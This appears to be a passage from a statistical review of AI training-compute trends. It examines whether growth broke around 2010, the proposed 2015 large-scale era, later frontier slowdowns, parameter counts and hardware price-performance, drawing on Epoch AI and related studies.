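| 2012 | 8 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2013 | 10 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

Typical training compute rose about 45-fold between 2010 and 2012, more than twice as much as the later trend would predict, and then stopped rising for a year. This could be a one-time jump on top of the change in slope, but it could easily be chance. The yearly samples are tiny, and the systems in them are not independent. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, built four of the five systems from 2011. A change in slope without a jump is still the simplest description, though the data are too thin to rule out a several-fold jump.

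### The case for 2010

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 on historical grounds, because systems that preceded AlexNet already had the features that made it famous. As early as 2005, researchers had described how useful GPUs could be for training large models, and by 2009 one group had used them to train a network with 100 million parameters. In 2010 a neural language model by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat every competitor on a test based on text from the Wall Street Journal. In speech recognition, the organisers of a 2009 workshop, including Geoffrey Hinton, argued that the field would need deep networks. By 2012 four of the leading speech laboratories had set out the same view in a joint paper.

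Sevilla and colleagues consider GPU training of large models to have been common by 2010, whereas OpenAI describes the use of GPUs in machine learning as uncommon before 2012. The examples above prove that GPU training was possible and that some specialists knew its value, but they are too few to show that it was common. A trend in typical compute depends more on widespread adoption than on the first successful use, which favours a date somewhat after 2010 or a transition lasting several years.

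OpenAI's account of the following years also helps to explain why the slope changed. Moving from an ordinary processor to a GPU speeds up training once, which by itself would produce a level shift, whereas a lasting increase in the growth rate requires something that keeps growing. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, and new training methods then let developers spread a run over still more chips. Faster chips contributed, but OpenAI attributes most of the growth to researchers who repeatedly found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

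### Why the 2018 and 2022 growth rates differ

Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of 11.5 a year, compared with 4.4 if it doubles every 5.6 months. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the years covered. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period of the 2018 study, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 systems, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Even with twice as many systems as OpenAI had used, the data from those five years could not rule out the slower 5.6-month doubling time.

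For the 62 systems after AlphaZero, from December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months. Growth was faster both before and after AlphaZero than over the full period, which has a doubling time of 5.7 months. The first trend line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second begins 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a single line through all the data is flatter than either.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" favors the explanation that a separate group of very large corporate models appeared in late 2015 and raised the end of the first trend line. Without that group, the doubling time up to AlphaZero is 4.5 months. The paper also cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that the 2018 trend did not continue. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

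Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute rather than the 300,000 times estimated earlier. The new figure may exclude the simulated games that generated the training data, although Epoch AI describes those games as the main use of the program's compute. With the new figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, almost the same as the 2022 result. But the table also lists Google's September 2016 translation system at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which gives a doubling every 3.5 months from AlexNet. Over such a short period, the estimated growth rate for the largest models depends heavily on which system is used as the endpoint.

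## How far the 2010 compute break depends on the data

The slope before 2010 is estimated from 19 models released over 58 years, and the researchers who compiled the dataset chose those models long after their release. A different selection could have changed that slope and made the break smaller.

### The thin early record

The early systems in Epoch AI's current table performed very different tasks, including playing checkers and backgammon, classifying vowels, reading handwritten digits and predicting bankruptcies. A trend across them partly reflects which tasks researchers took up in each decade, and growth within a single task could be much slower. AT&T's digit-reading networks used 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP in 1989 and 2.8 × 10¹² in 1998, not quite double, whereas the general trend would predict a 32-fold increase over those nine years.

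Epoch AI describes its coverage of the period before 2010 as quite sparse. In June 2026 its full database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. The early entries come mainly from textbooks and reviews, not from a systematic search.

Still, the early slope has changed little as the data have grown. The current table gives compute estimates for 62 models from 1950 to 2009, about three times as many as the 2022 paper used. A straight line fitted to them gives a doubling time of 20.5 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 25 months, compared with 21.3 months in the paper. The typical model lies a factor of about 70 above or below this line, but the data span 60 years, which is long enough to show a clear slope despite the scatter. No single model affects the slope much either. Removing the most extreme one, a 2008 network that used only 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP, changes it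 by less than 0.01 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

### How selection could bend the slopes

A bias that affects all years equally moves a trend line up or down without changing its slope. To create the whole gap between the slopes, a bias would have to inflate the later models' compute by a further 0.48 OOM every year, or a factor of more than 500,000 between 2010 and 2022. None of the known biases is likely to be anywhere near that large, but several could explain part of the gap.

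Choosing models in hindsight probably exaggerates the break. Epoch AI's rules allow models to be included for their historical significance, and according to its documentation, many neural-network breakthroughs performed worse than other techniques but influenced later work. The early sample therefore overrepresents the precursors of deep learning, which were mostly small academic projects. If companies and statisticians were already running much larger computing jobs in the 2000s, the true early slope was steeper than the measured one.

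It is harder to tell whether choosing models by citations exaggerates or understates the break. A paper from 2018 had only a few years to reach 1,000 citations before the 2022 study, so only very prominent recent papers qualified. Prominent papers tend to use more compute, which would steepen the later slope. Sevilla and colleagues expect the opposite, because the largest models in their data grew more slowly than the rest. Overweighting those models would lengthen the later doubling time and understate the break.

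A newer rule is more troubling in principle because it selects on the quantity under study. Epoch AI now counts a model as notable if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher. Few if any early models could have qualified this way, so the rule mostly adds expensive recent ones. For families of related models, Epoch AI also favors the version that used the most compute. Both rules would steepen the later slope, but the 2022 regressions showed the break before the cost rule was introduced.

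Sevilla and colleagues do not expect the restriction to English-language papers to matter much, since most scientific research is published in English. The shortage of data on commercial systems is a bigger concern. Leaving out industrial systems from the 2000s would make the early slope too flat, and leaving out undisclosed models from recent years would do the same to the later slope.

The 2022 paper also left out systems with unusually little compute. It dropped any model whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within 18 months of it. This removed five models, and the paper notes that such outliers often came from new domains such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek. These models are recent, so dropping them raises the end of the later trend line. But even if all five were three orders of magnitude below the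 trend and were published three years after the average date, restoring them would lower the later slope by only about 0.05 orders of magnitude per year.

Counting only the final training run could make the slope too low or too high. If developers now run more experiments for each final run than they once did, total compute has grown faster than final-run compute. But very large runs are also harder to repeat. Sevilla and colleagues cite GPT-3, whose developers found a mistake in their data preparation after training and could not afford to train the model again. If early researchers typically trained a network many times and later ones only once or twice, total compute has grown more slowly than final-run compute. A hundredfold change in the ratio of total to final-run compute over 12 years would alter the slope by 0.17 OOM per year, about a third of the gap.

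The paper also considers a larger sample of, say, 1,000 models. The added models would mostly come from less cited papers and use less compute. If they were spread evenly over the eras, the trend lines would shift down but keep their slopes. But obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones, so the paper predicts that a larger sample would slightly lengthen the early doubling time. It also predicts a shorter recent doubling time, because compute had been growing faster for smaller models than for the largest. Both changes would widen the break, but neither has clearly happened so far. The early doubling time is slightly shorter in the current table than in the paper, and the later one has stayed between 5 and 6 months.

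### Record-setters, domains and noisy estimates

Sevilla and colleagues moved the boundary to 2012, which hardly changed either slope, and also repeated their regressions on several subsets of the data. The table shows the results and the fits to Epoch AI's larger dataset.

| Data | Doubling time before, months | Doubling time after, months |
|---|---|---|
| All models, 2022 paper | 21.3 (19 models) | 5.6 (98 models) |
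| Without the large-scale models | 21.3 (19) | 5.6 (77) |
| Record-setters only | 19.9 (10) | 7.2 (7, to 2016) |
| Vision | – | 6.0 (25) |
| Language | – | 4.8 (36) |
| Games | – | 4.5 (13) |
| Other domains | – | 6.8 (19) |
| Epoch AI's current data | 20.5 (62) | 5.4 (428) |

The domain figures start in 2009, so they cannot show a break within any domain. They do count against the alternative explanation that typical compute rose because researchers moved to tasks that need more of it. Compute grew quickly within vision, language and the remaining domains other than games. The 95% intervals for these three doubling times extend no higher than 8.2 months, about half the lower limit for the years before 2010. The games estimate is uninformative on its own because its interval runs from rapid growth to rapid decline.

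Random errors in the estimates matter less than their size suggests, because they are already part of the scatter around the fitted lines, which the confidence intervals reflect. The paper allowed for errors of up to a factor of two. Epoch AI is now more cautious and considers its "confident" estimates accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. An error that drifted over time would matter more because it would change the slope, but even a drift by a factor of 30 between 2010 and 2022 would change it by only 0.12 OOM per year.

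Record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier model, provide much weaker support for the break. In the 2022 paper, their doubling time fell from 19.9 months before 2009 to 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016. The 95% intervals, 14.4 to 30.4 months and 3.1 to 11.9 months, do not overlap, but the estimates are based on ten and seven models, respectively. The paper cautions against regressions on record-setters because outliers can dominate them.

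The larger dataset supports that warning. Epoch AI's table now includes two Google language models from June 2007. The larger used 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about three times as much as AlexNet did five years later, and no model in the table exceeded it until 2013. Between the record of June 1987 and this one, compute doubled every 9.4 months. From there to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest model in the table, it doubled every 7.6 months. Measured this way, the record's growth rate hardly changed around 2010. The bigger change came in 1987, when a network called NetTalk broke a record that had stood since 1960.

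Without the two Google models, the break returns, with the record doubling every 13.4 months from 1987 to 2010 and every 5.4 months from 2010 to 2025. Whether they belong in the series is debatable, because they predict words from counts of word sequences and do not learn by backpropagation. But they were real learning systems that used a lot of compute, and a history of neural networks could easily overlook them. Leaving them out of the fit to all 62 early models changes the doubling time only from 20.5 to 21.7 months. The break in typical compute is therefore robust, but the break in the largest training runs depends on how one classifies these two models.

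### Why model size shows no break in 2010

Model parameter counts are a second series that reaches back to the 1950s. Researchers can usually read them from a paper or work them out from the network's design, so they are less uncertain than training compute. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), by Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón, covers 139 systems from 1952 onwards and finds no discontinuity in 2011 or 2012 in any domain. Model size doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, when language models alone began to grow much faster.

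The article suggests that deep learning continued an existing trend and became prominent when neural networks overtook other methods, but it describes its support for this conclusion as weak. The slopes were estimated by eye, and there were far more data for the years after 2010 than for those before.

In a larger study, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues collected 238 models and fitted one regression line to the 109 released before 2018. Model size in that period doubled every 39 months, with a 95% interval of about 36 to 41. A single line for 1952 to 2018 assumes that there was no break in 2010, so it cannot test for one. It may also hide some acceleration, because the 39-month doubling time is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of 18 to 24 months since 2000 unless growth was faster after 2000 than before. Villalobos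 and colleagues note that 80% of their models date from after 2010 and that the data are reliable only for the last decade.

Even so, size and compute clearly behaved differently in the 2010s. Training compute depends on three things:

Training compute = parameters × training examples processed × operations per parameter per example

If compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2018, it grew by about 5.2 orders of magnitude, while parameters, doubling every 18 to 24 months, grew by only 1.2 to 1.6. The remaining factor of roughly 4,000 to 10,000 must come from the other two terms. In the 2000s, parameters and compute had doubled at about the same pace. Taken at face value, the two series imply that developers began to train models much more intensively around 2010, while model size kept growing at its old rate.

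Training compute can grow faster than parameter count for several technical reasons. An image network applies the same weights at many positions, so each parameter takes part in many operations. Systems that learn games can generate almost unlimited training data by playing against themselves. AlphaZero had fewer parameters than AlexNet but used more than 200 times as much compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. Faster chips also let researchers train a network of the same size on more examples.

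Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of systems. Statistical language models from the 2000s, such as the 2005 translation system Hiero, had very many parameters because the number grew with the vocabulary, but each parameter needed little computation. Including them raises early model sizes and flattens the trend that follows. From 2018 the mix of systems shifted towards large language models, which have many parameters for their compute, and model size grew faster.

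Parameter counts therefore do not refute the break in compute, but they weaken the idea that everything about AI models began to grow faster in 2010. They make the compute break look more like a change in how researchers trained their models.

### A step or a smooth acceleration

Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that growth in compute accelerated smoothly, which remains an alternative to a sharp break. The study's formal tests use only data from 2010 to May 2024, so they cannot compare growth before and after 2010. The study also required at least ten models on each side of any break. Its results are still relevant to whether growth kept accelerating after 2010.

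The evidence on whether growth has accelerated is mixed. Steady exponential growth fit slightly better by BIC, but the hyperbolic curve did slightly better in cross-validation, with a mean squared error of 3.24 against 3.27. Both margins are too small to settle the question. Epoch AI also found that compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year from 2010 to June 2020, but 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, which suggests that growth was faster in the later years. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

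Across the 62 early models in Epoch AI's table, compute grew by 0.11 OOM per year among the 13 from before 1986 and by 0.25 among the 49 from 1986 to 2009, so growth may have sped up well before deep learning. The difference is about two standard errors, and a Chow test for a break at the start of 1986 gives an F of 3.2. That is just above the threshold for a date fixed in advance but far below the 5.86 needed for a date chosen after looking at the data.

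If this early acceleration was real and had continued at the same pace, the slope would have averaged about 0.34 OOM per year since 2010, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The actual slope in the current data is 0.67, so constant acceleration at the early rate cannot explain the later growth. A curve with increasing acceleration could still fit, as could a transition that lasted a decade.

The data are sparsest in the years that could distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. The table has compute estimates for only 11 models from 2005 to 2009, and they span almost nine orders of magnitude, so either kind of change could fit them.

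### The test nobody has published

No published study appears to have tested for a break in the full compute series, from the 1950s to the present, even though Epoch AI's database is free to download and many researchers have used it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, plots the data since 2010 under the heading of the deep learning era and gives a doubling time of about six months. The chart is based on the premise of a separate era and includes no test of whether the data require one.

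The nearest alternative, *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), uses different data. It fits a chain of S-shaped curves to historical statistics on AI in academia and industry, with one curve for each "wave" of the field. The chain fits the points more closely than a single curve does, but adding waves would improve the fit even if they had no real meaning.

A proper test would search for the break date and compare a sharp break with a gradual one. A single equation can describe both:

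log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t + d·w·ln(1 + e^((t − T)/w))

The slope is b long before the date T and b + d long after it. The width w sets how quickly the slope changes, with about three-quarters of the change happening between T − 2w and T + 2w. When w is close to zero, the curve becomes two joined straight lines. When w is 10 years, the acceleration takes about 40 years. An interval for w would show how sudden the change was, and an interval for T would show whether 2010 is a better date than 2005 or 2013. The analyst should also fit a straight line, a parabola and a hyperbolic curve, and compare all four models using BIC and their predictions for years left out of the fit.

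The search that Jaffe and Sherburn ran on their benchmark is a good template, partly because it required only three models on each side of a break. The usual 15% trimming would exclude 2010 from the search, because only 62 of the roughly 490 models in Epoch AI's current data, or 13%, date from before 2010. That share shrinks as new models are added, so it is better to require a minimum number of models on each side.

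The resampling should also draw whole papers or laboratories instead of individual models. Three of the five models from 2009 share a publication date and the same basic method, so drawing them separately would overstate the evidence. The size of the simulated errors should depend on Epoch AI's confidence labels, and the analyst should repeat the test without the 2007 Google models and without models that qualified only because of their cost.

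Better data on the years just before 2010 would improve a test for the supposed break much more than adding recent models, which would help little. Epoch AI's table lists 25 systems from 2007 to 2009, including several entries in Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations, and 17 of them still have no compute estimate.

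## Later breaks in the compute data: 2015, 2018 and 2020

Researchers have proposed three breaks in the compute data after the one around 2010: late 2015, when some companies began to train unusually large models; about 2018, when compute for the largest models began to grow more slowly; and 2020, when growth in compute for the largest language models also slowed. All three claims concern models near the top of the compute range, so they depend on how an analyst selects those models.

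### The proposed large-scale era

Sevilla and colleagues divided the models released since 2016 into two groups. The large-scale group began with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, with compute two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend. Compute in this group doubled every 9 to 11 months, while compute for the remaining models continued to double about every 6 months. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that large companies had the budgets to break away from the old trend, but they say they are not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

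They first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a rule that reproduced their choice. The rule compares each model with others published within two years of it:

Z = (log compute of the model − average log compute of its contemporaries) / standard deviation of its contemporaries

A model counts as large-scale if Z is at least 0.76. This rule cannot show that large-scale models are a distinct group, because some models will exceed the threshold in any population. In a normal distribution, 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. That would be about 19 of the 83 models in the paper's comparison of thresholds, and the actual number was 20.

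| Threshold | Large-scale models | Share of the 83 | Share expected in one normal population | Doubling time, large-scale (95% interval) | Doubling time, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 24% | 22% | 10.3 months (7.6–21.9) | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 31% | 27% | 10.7 months (7.8–19.5) | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 39% | 29% | 11.6 months (8.3–22.1) | 6.7 months |

The paper notes that changing the threshold hardly affects the growth rates. But a truly separate group would have few models just below it, and the paper lists 13 models that could reasonably go on either side of the line, which is a lot for a category of about 20. The lowest threshold does include more models than expected from a single population, but the excess is less than two standard errors.

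The paper's best argument for two groups is that the other models continued the old trend. However, it removed large models only from the later years, which was bound to lower the later line. With every model included, the line for 2010 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the line for 2016 to 2022 starts at 1 × 10¹⁹, only about three times higher. The doubling times are 5.3 and 6.7 months, and their intervals overlap almost entirely, so in data this scattered the two lines hardly show a break.

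Newer data have also filled in the compute gap below AlphaGo. Epoch AI's current table lists the October 2015 version at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only 1.3 times as much as the language model SNM-skip used in December 2014.

### The two AlphaGo outliers

Much of the apparent slowdown among large models comes from two later versions of the program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts both above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times as much as any earlier model. By their count, no other model reached that scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. Models this large near the start of a trend line make later growth look slower.

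The effect is clearest among the record-setters. Excluding the two programs shortens the doubling time of the compute record between 2016 and 2022 from 8.5 months to 7.5, close to the 7.2 months of the preceding period. The share of variation that the fitted line explains rises from 66% to 93%. The number of record-setters also rises, from seven to nine, because some models that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now count as records.

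The same distortion appears within the large-scale group. Its compute doubled every 3.0 months up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards, but every 10.7 months over the two periods combined. Overall growth was slower than in either period only because compute dropped between them, after the AlphaGo programs.

Cost estimates collected by Sevilla and colleagues also make AlphaGo Zero look like an exception. The estimates are $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. If these rough figures are right, DeepMind spent an unusually large amount on AlphaGo Zero, and budgets did not stay at that level.

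Epoch AI has since cut its estimate for AlphaGo Master to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This and the revised figure for AlphaGo Zero are each less than a hundredth of the earlier estimates. With the new figures, neither program is an outlier, and AlphaStar becomes the first model above 10²³ FLOP.

### A stall and a kink

Instead of two groups, the data could show a single trend that slowed down. Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) compared newer models with OpenAI's 2018 trend line. Compute for the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the following three years. To get back to OpenAI's line, a developer would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

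This stall is evidence against a single unbroken trend. Sevilla and colleagues took it as evidence against a single trend, but a single trend that slowed in 2017 or 2018 would explain it equally well.

The date of the stall depends on AlphaGo Zero, whose compute later models did not exceed by much. In Epoch AI's revised table, the stall comes earlier. Google's translation system set a record in September 2016, and the record rose by only a third over almost three years. It then rose quickly again, and by May 2020 GPT-3 had used 47 times as much compute as the translation system. The run that Lyzhov thought would be so expensive came in December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, which used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-3.

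In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) formally tested for a slowdown among models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a kink fitted much better than a straight one. Its BIC advantage was 32, and a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence.

But this sample is very sensitive to outliers. While AlphaGo Zero held the record at more than 10²³ FLOP, no model below 10²² could qualify. This rule removed the smaller models from the years just after AlphaGo Zero, which raises the start of the later segment and flattens its slope.

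OpenAI's GPT models offer some independent support for a slowdown. Lohn notes that the gaps between the first four models lasted about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. According to Epoch AI's figures, compute rose by factors of about 110, 160 and 70 across those gaps, so broadly similar increases took longer each time. Lohn connects the slowdown to diminishing returns. On one set of programming problems, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the success rate only from about 64% to 74%.

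### Epoch AI's comparison of trend shapes

Epoch AI published the most thorough comparison in 2024, using compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. It fitted four trends: a straight line on the log scale, a change in slope, a change in slope that also allows a jump, and a hyperbolic curve. It then repeated the comparison for narrower groups of models. A "top ten" model ranked among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The table gives the BIC scores, which are comparable only within a column.

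| Trend | Notable models | Top ten | Top ten without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Notable language models | Top ten language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | **1351.9** | 239.3 | 222.4 | **682.7** | 151.2 |
| Slope break | 1358.1 | 201.4 | **201.5** | 693.2 | 136.3 |
| Break with a jump | 1361.3 | **195.1** | 203.2 | 694.8 | **135.7** |
| Hyperbolic curve | 1354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 | 693.3 | 169.9 |

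For all notable models together, the straight line scores best. The best-fitting slope break is an acceleration in December 2018, but the interval for its date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, so the data are little help in dating any break.

The straight line's 6.2-point BIC lead over the slope break is also weaker evidence than it appears. The BIC scores and p-values are consistent with each other only if Epoch AI counted three more parameters for the slope break than for the straight line. A fit whose segments meet at the break needs only two more, the change in slope and the date. With two, the slope break would score 1352.3, practically tied with the straight line. Epoch AI also found the break preferable in 42% of bootstrap samples.

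The evidence is much clearer for the top ten, and it points in the opposite direction. A slope break beats the straight line by 37.9 points, or by 20.9 points without the two AlphaGo programs. Epoch AI prefers the version without them, in which growth slows to 4.2 times a year after the start of 2018. The interval for the break date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. With the AlphaGo programs included, growth slows to 3.3 times a year.

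The result does not depend on choosing ten models. Epoch AI repeated the test for every group from the top 5 to the top 20, and a broken trend scored best in every bootstrap sample. But the scores match those from the version that includes the AlphaGo programs, so this check does not show how well the result holds without them.

Cross-validation supports the slowdown less strongly than BIC does. Without the AlphaGo programs, the slope break reduces the mean squared prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The two methods disagreed on Google DeepMind's largest models, where a break with a jump beat the straight line by 33.7 BIC points but predicted held-out models worse. Epoch AI kept the straight line. A BIC advantage of about 30, like Lohn's, is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests.

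### Why typical and frontier models differ

Notable models typically lie a factor of about 65 above or below their trend line, compared with about 7 for frontier models (the top-ten sample). This scatter makes a break harder to detect, but the notable sample is also larger, with 333 models against roughly 90. If the models were spread evenly over time and the break came in the middle, the standard error of a change in slope would be about 0.1 OOM per year in both samples, so noise alone doesn't explain their different results.

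According to Epoch AI, compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models between 2010 and June 2020. A few developers were scaling up much faster than everyone else. After 2018, compute growth for frontier models slowed to roughly the average rate for notable models.

A forecaster starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 would have predicted that the largest model of December 2023 would use either 2 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on which of these rates they applied, a 15-fold difference. Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

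Some of the frontier's fast early growth, and some of its later slowdown, may come from defining the frontier as the top ten models. Reaching the top ten was easy when there were few models and became harder as their number grew. Epoch AI's current table has 5 models from 2010, 20 from 2017, 62 from 2021 and 54 from 2024. The growing number of models would have steepened the frontier's trend until about 2021 even if the typical model's compute had grown at a constant rate, and the effect would then have faded. The published comparison does not correct for this.

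Other explanations involve real changes in AI development. Epoch AI suggests that developers in the early 2010s used far less compute than they had available, so they could scale up quickly on small clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes, including budget limits, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, and the global chip shortage, although the shortage began in 2020, too late to explain a slowdown in 2018.

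### Language models around 2020

Language models reached the frontier because their compute grew faster than the rest of the field's. From June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, to May 2024, compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, with no clear break. Epoch AI started its analysis in June 2017 because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models.

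Growth in training compute slowed for the ten largest language models. The best estimate for the date of the change is June 2020, just after GPT-3, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Compute then grew by a factor of 5.0 a year, but the interval for that rate is 3.1 to 7.3, so the slowdown may have been much smaller.

According to Epoch AI, language models started with little training compute, which could grow quickly only until they caught up with the largest models of any kind. After that, they faced the same limits on money and hardware as those models. If this is right, the 2020 break reflects language models catching up, not a new break in AI training compute as a whole.

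### What remains of the three eras

By 2024, Epoch AI had replaced the 0.76 threshold with the running top ten, which it considers less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. For 2010 to May 2024, the change raises the measured growth rate among the largest models from 3.7 times a year to 5.3.

Defining the frontier as a running top ten also removes the reason for a separate era from late 2015. A top ten exists in every year, so the frontier has no starting date, and an analyst can only test whether its growth rate changed. Rahman and colleagues still use the term "large-scale", but for any model above a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP. As compute grows, more and more models cross that threshold, even if the trend never changes.

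The three eras therefore reduce to one large change around 2010 and a smaller, less certain slowdown at the frontier around 2018. Compute growth for typical models rose by about 0.48 OOM per year around 2010. Growth at the frontier fell by roughly 0.2 OOM per year around 2018, judging by the rates of 6.9 and 4.2 times a year. Neither 2015 nor 2020 marks a clear break in the overall trend.

### Growth since 2020 and undisclosed compute

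Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 shows no further slowdown. The compute trend among the five largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI's summary of key findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the annual factor, which includes the 4.2 estimated for the frontier after 2018.

The recent part of this trend is becoming harder to check. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and listed another 86 that might exceed it but whose developers had not published enough detail to confirm this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most compute-intensive systems. Epoch AI's table of notable models ends in September 2025 and has no compute estimates for GPT-5, Gemini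 2.5 or Claude 4. The largest known run is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold each year, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026.

When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are known, then uses the curves to estimate how much compute would produce the new model's scores. If a developer finds a more efficient training method, this approach can overestimate the compute it used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

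Epoch AI's speculative estimates may be off by a factor of 30, which equals about two years of growth at the current rate. If growth slowed from fivefold to threefold a year, the old and new trends would take almost seven years to differ by that factor. Averaging over many models would reveal the change sooner, but only if their errors were independent, and estimates from the same benchmark curves probably share some errors.

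## Hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency taken separately

A developer who wants more training compute can use better chips, use more chips, run them for longer or keep them busier. These factors multiply together:

Training compute = peak speed per dollar × dollars of hardware × training time × utilisation

Peak speed per dollar, or price-performance, is the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. The growth rates of the four factors, in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, add up to the growth rate of compute. That rate rose by about 0.48 OOM per year around 2010, so at least one of the factors must have started growing faster.

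A shorter version of the formula multiplies the cost of a training run by the amount of computing a dollar buys. The cost already includes training time, because a longer run uses up more of the chips' working life. Including run length as a separate factor would therefore count it twice.

The factors are easiest to separate for recent years. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in price-performance gives 4.7, close to the measured 5.

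In the longer formula, price-performance accounts for 0.13 of the 0.70 OOM per year and training time for 0.15. The remaining 0.42, a factor of about 2.6 per year, came from developers using more hardware per run and perhaps partly from better utilisation.

### Price-performance before and after 2010

Price-performance is the only factor with measurements going back many decades. AI Impacts' 2017 analysis *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports a tenfold improvement every eight years over the previous 75 years, and every four years over the previous 25. The cheapest GPUs improved more slowly, taking 10 to 16 years for each factor of ten. The table converts these rates to orders of magnitude (OOM) per year and adds two newer estimates from Epoch AI.

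| Hardware | Period | Growth in price-performance, OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | 75 years to 2017 | 0.13 |
| Computers in general | 25 years to 2017 | 0.25 |
| Cheapest GPUs | About 2007–2017 | 0.06–0.10 |
| 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 0.12 |
| AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 0.17 |

If better hardware had caused the break in compute, price-performance would have had to start improving about fourfold each year. No measured rate exceeds 1.8-fold a year.

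If anything, hardware progress slowed before 2010. AI Impacts found no particular slowdown in its GPU data between 2011 and 2017, although those GPUs improved more slowly than computers had over the previous 25 years. It cautions that the longer trends use slightly different measures. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, says Moore's law described growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s, but price-performance then doubled only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018.

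Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs found a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The study fitted a single line and did not test for a break in 2010, and its data cover only four years before then. Epoch AI dropped older GPUs because they predate general-purpose computing on graphics chips and most lack a published theoretical speed. It also could not publish the dataset, so outsiders cannot simply rerun the analysis with a breakpoint.

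Earlier estimates of GPU progress range from 0.07 to 0.20 OOM per year, a spread larger than any plausible break in the hardware trend. They differ partly because of numerical precision. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so the trend depends on the number format measured. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates that prices fall tenfold in 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 5 years for a 16-bit operation that combines multiplication and addition. Epoch AI suspects that the last estimate is unreliable because it rests on only nine data points.

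*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the type of chip that AI developers use, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, while release prices doubled about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore grew by roughly 0.12 OOM per year in 32-bit and 0.15 in 16-bit arithmetic, close to Epoch AI's rate for all GPUs.

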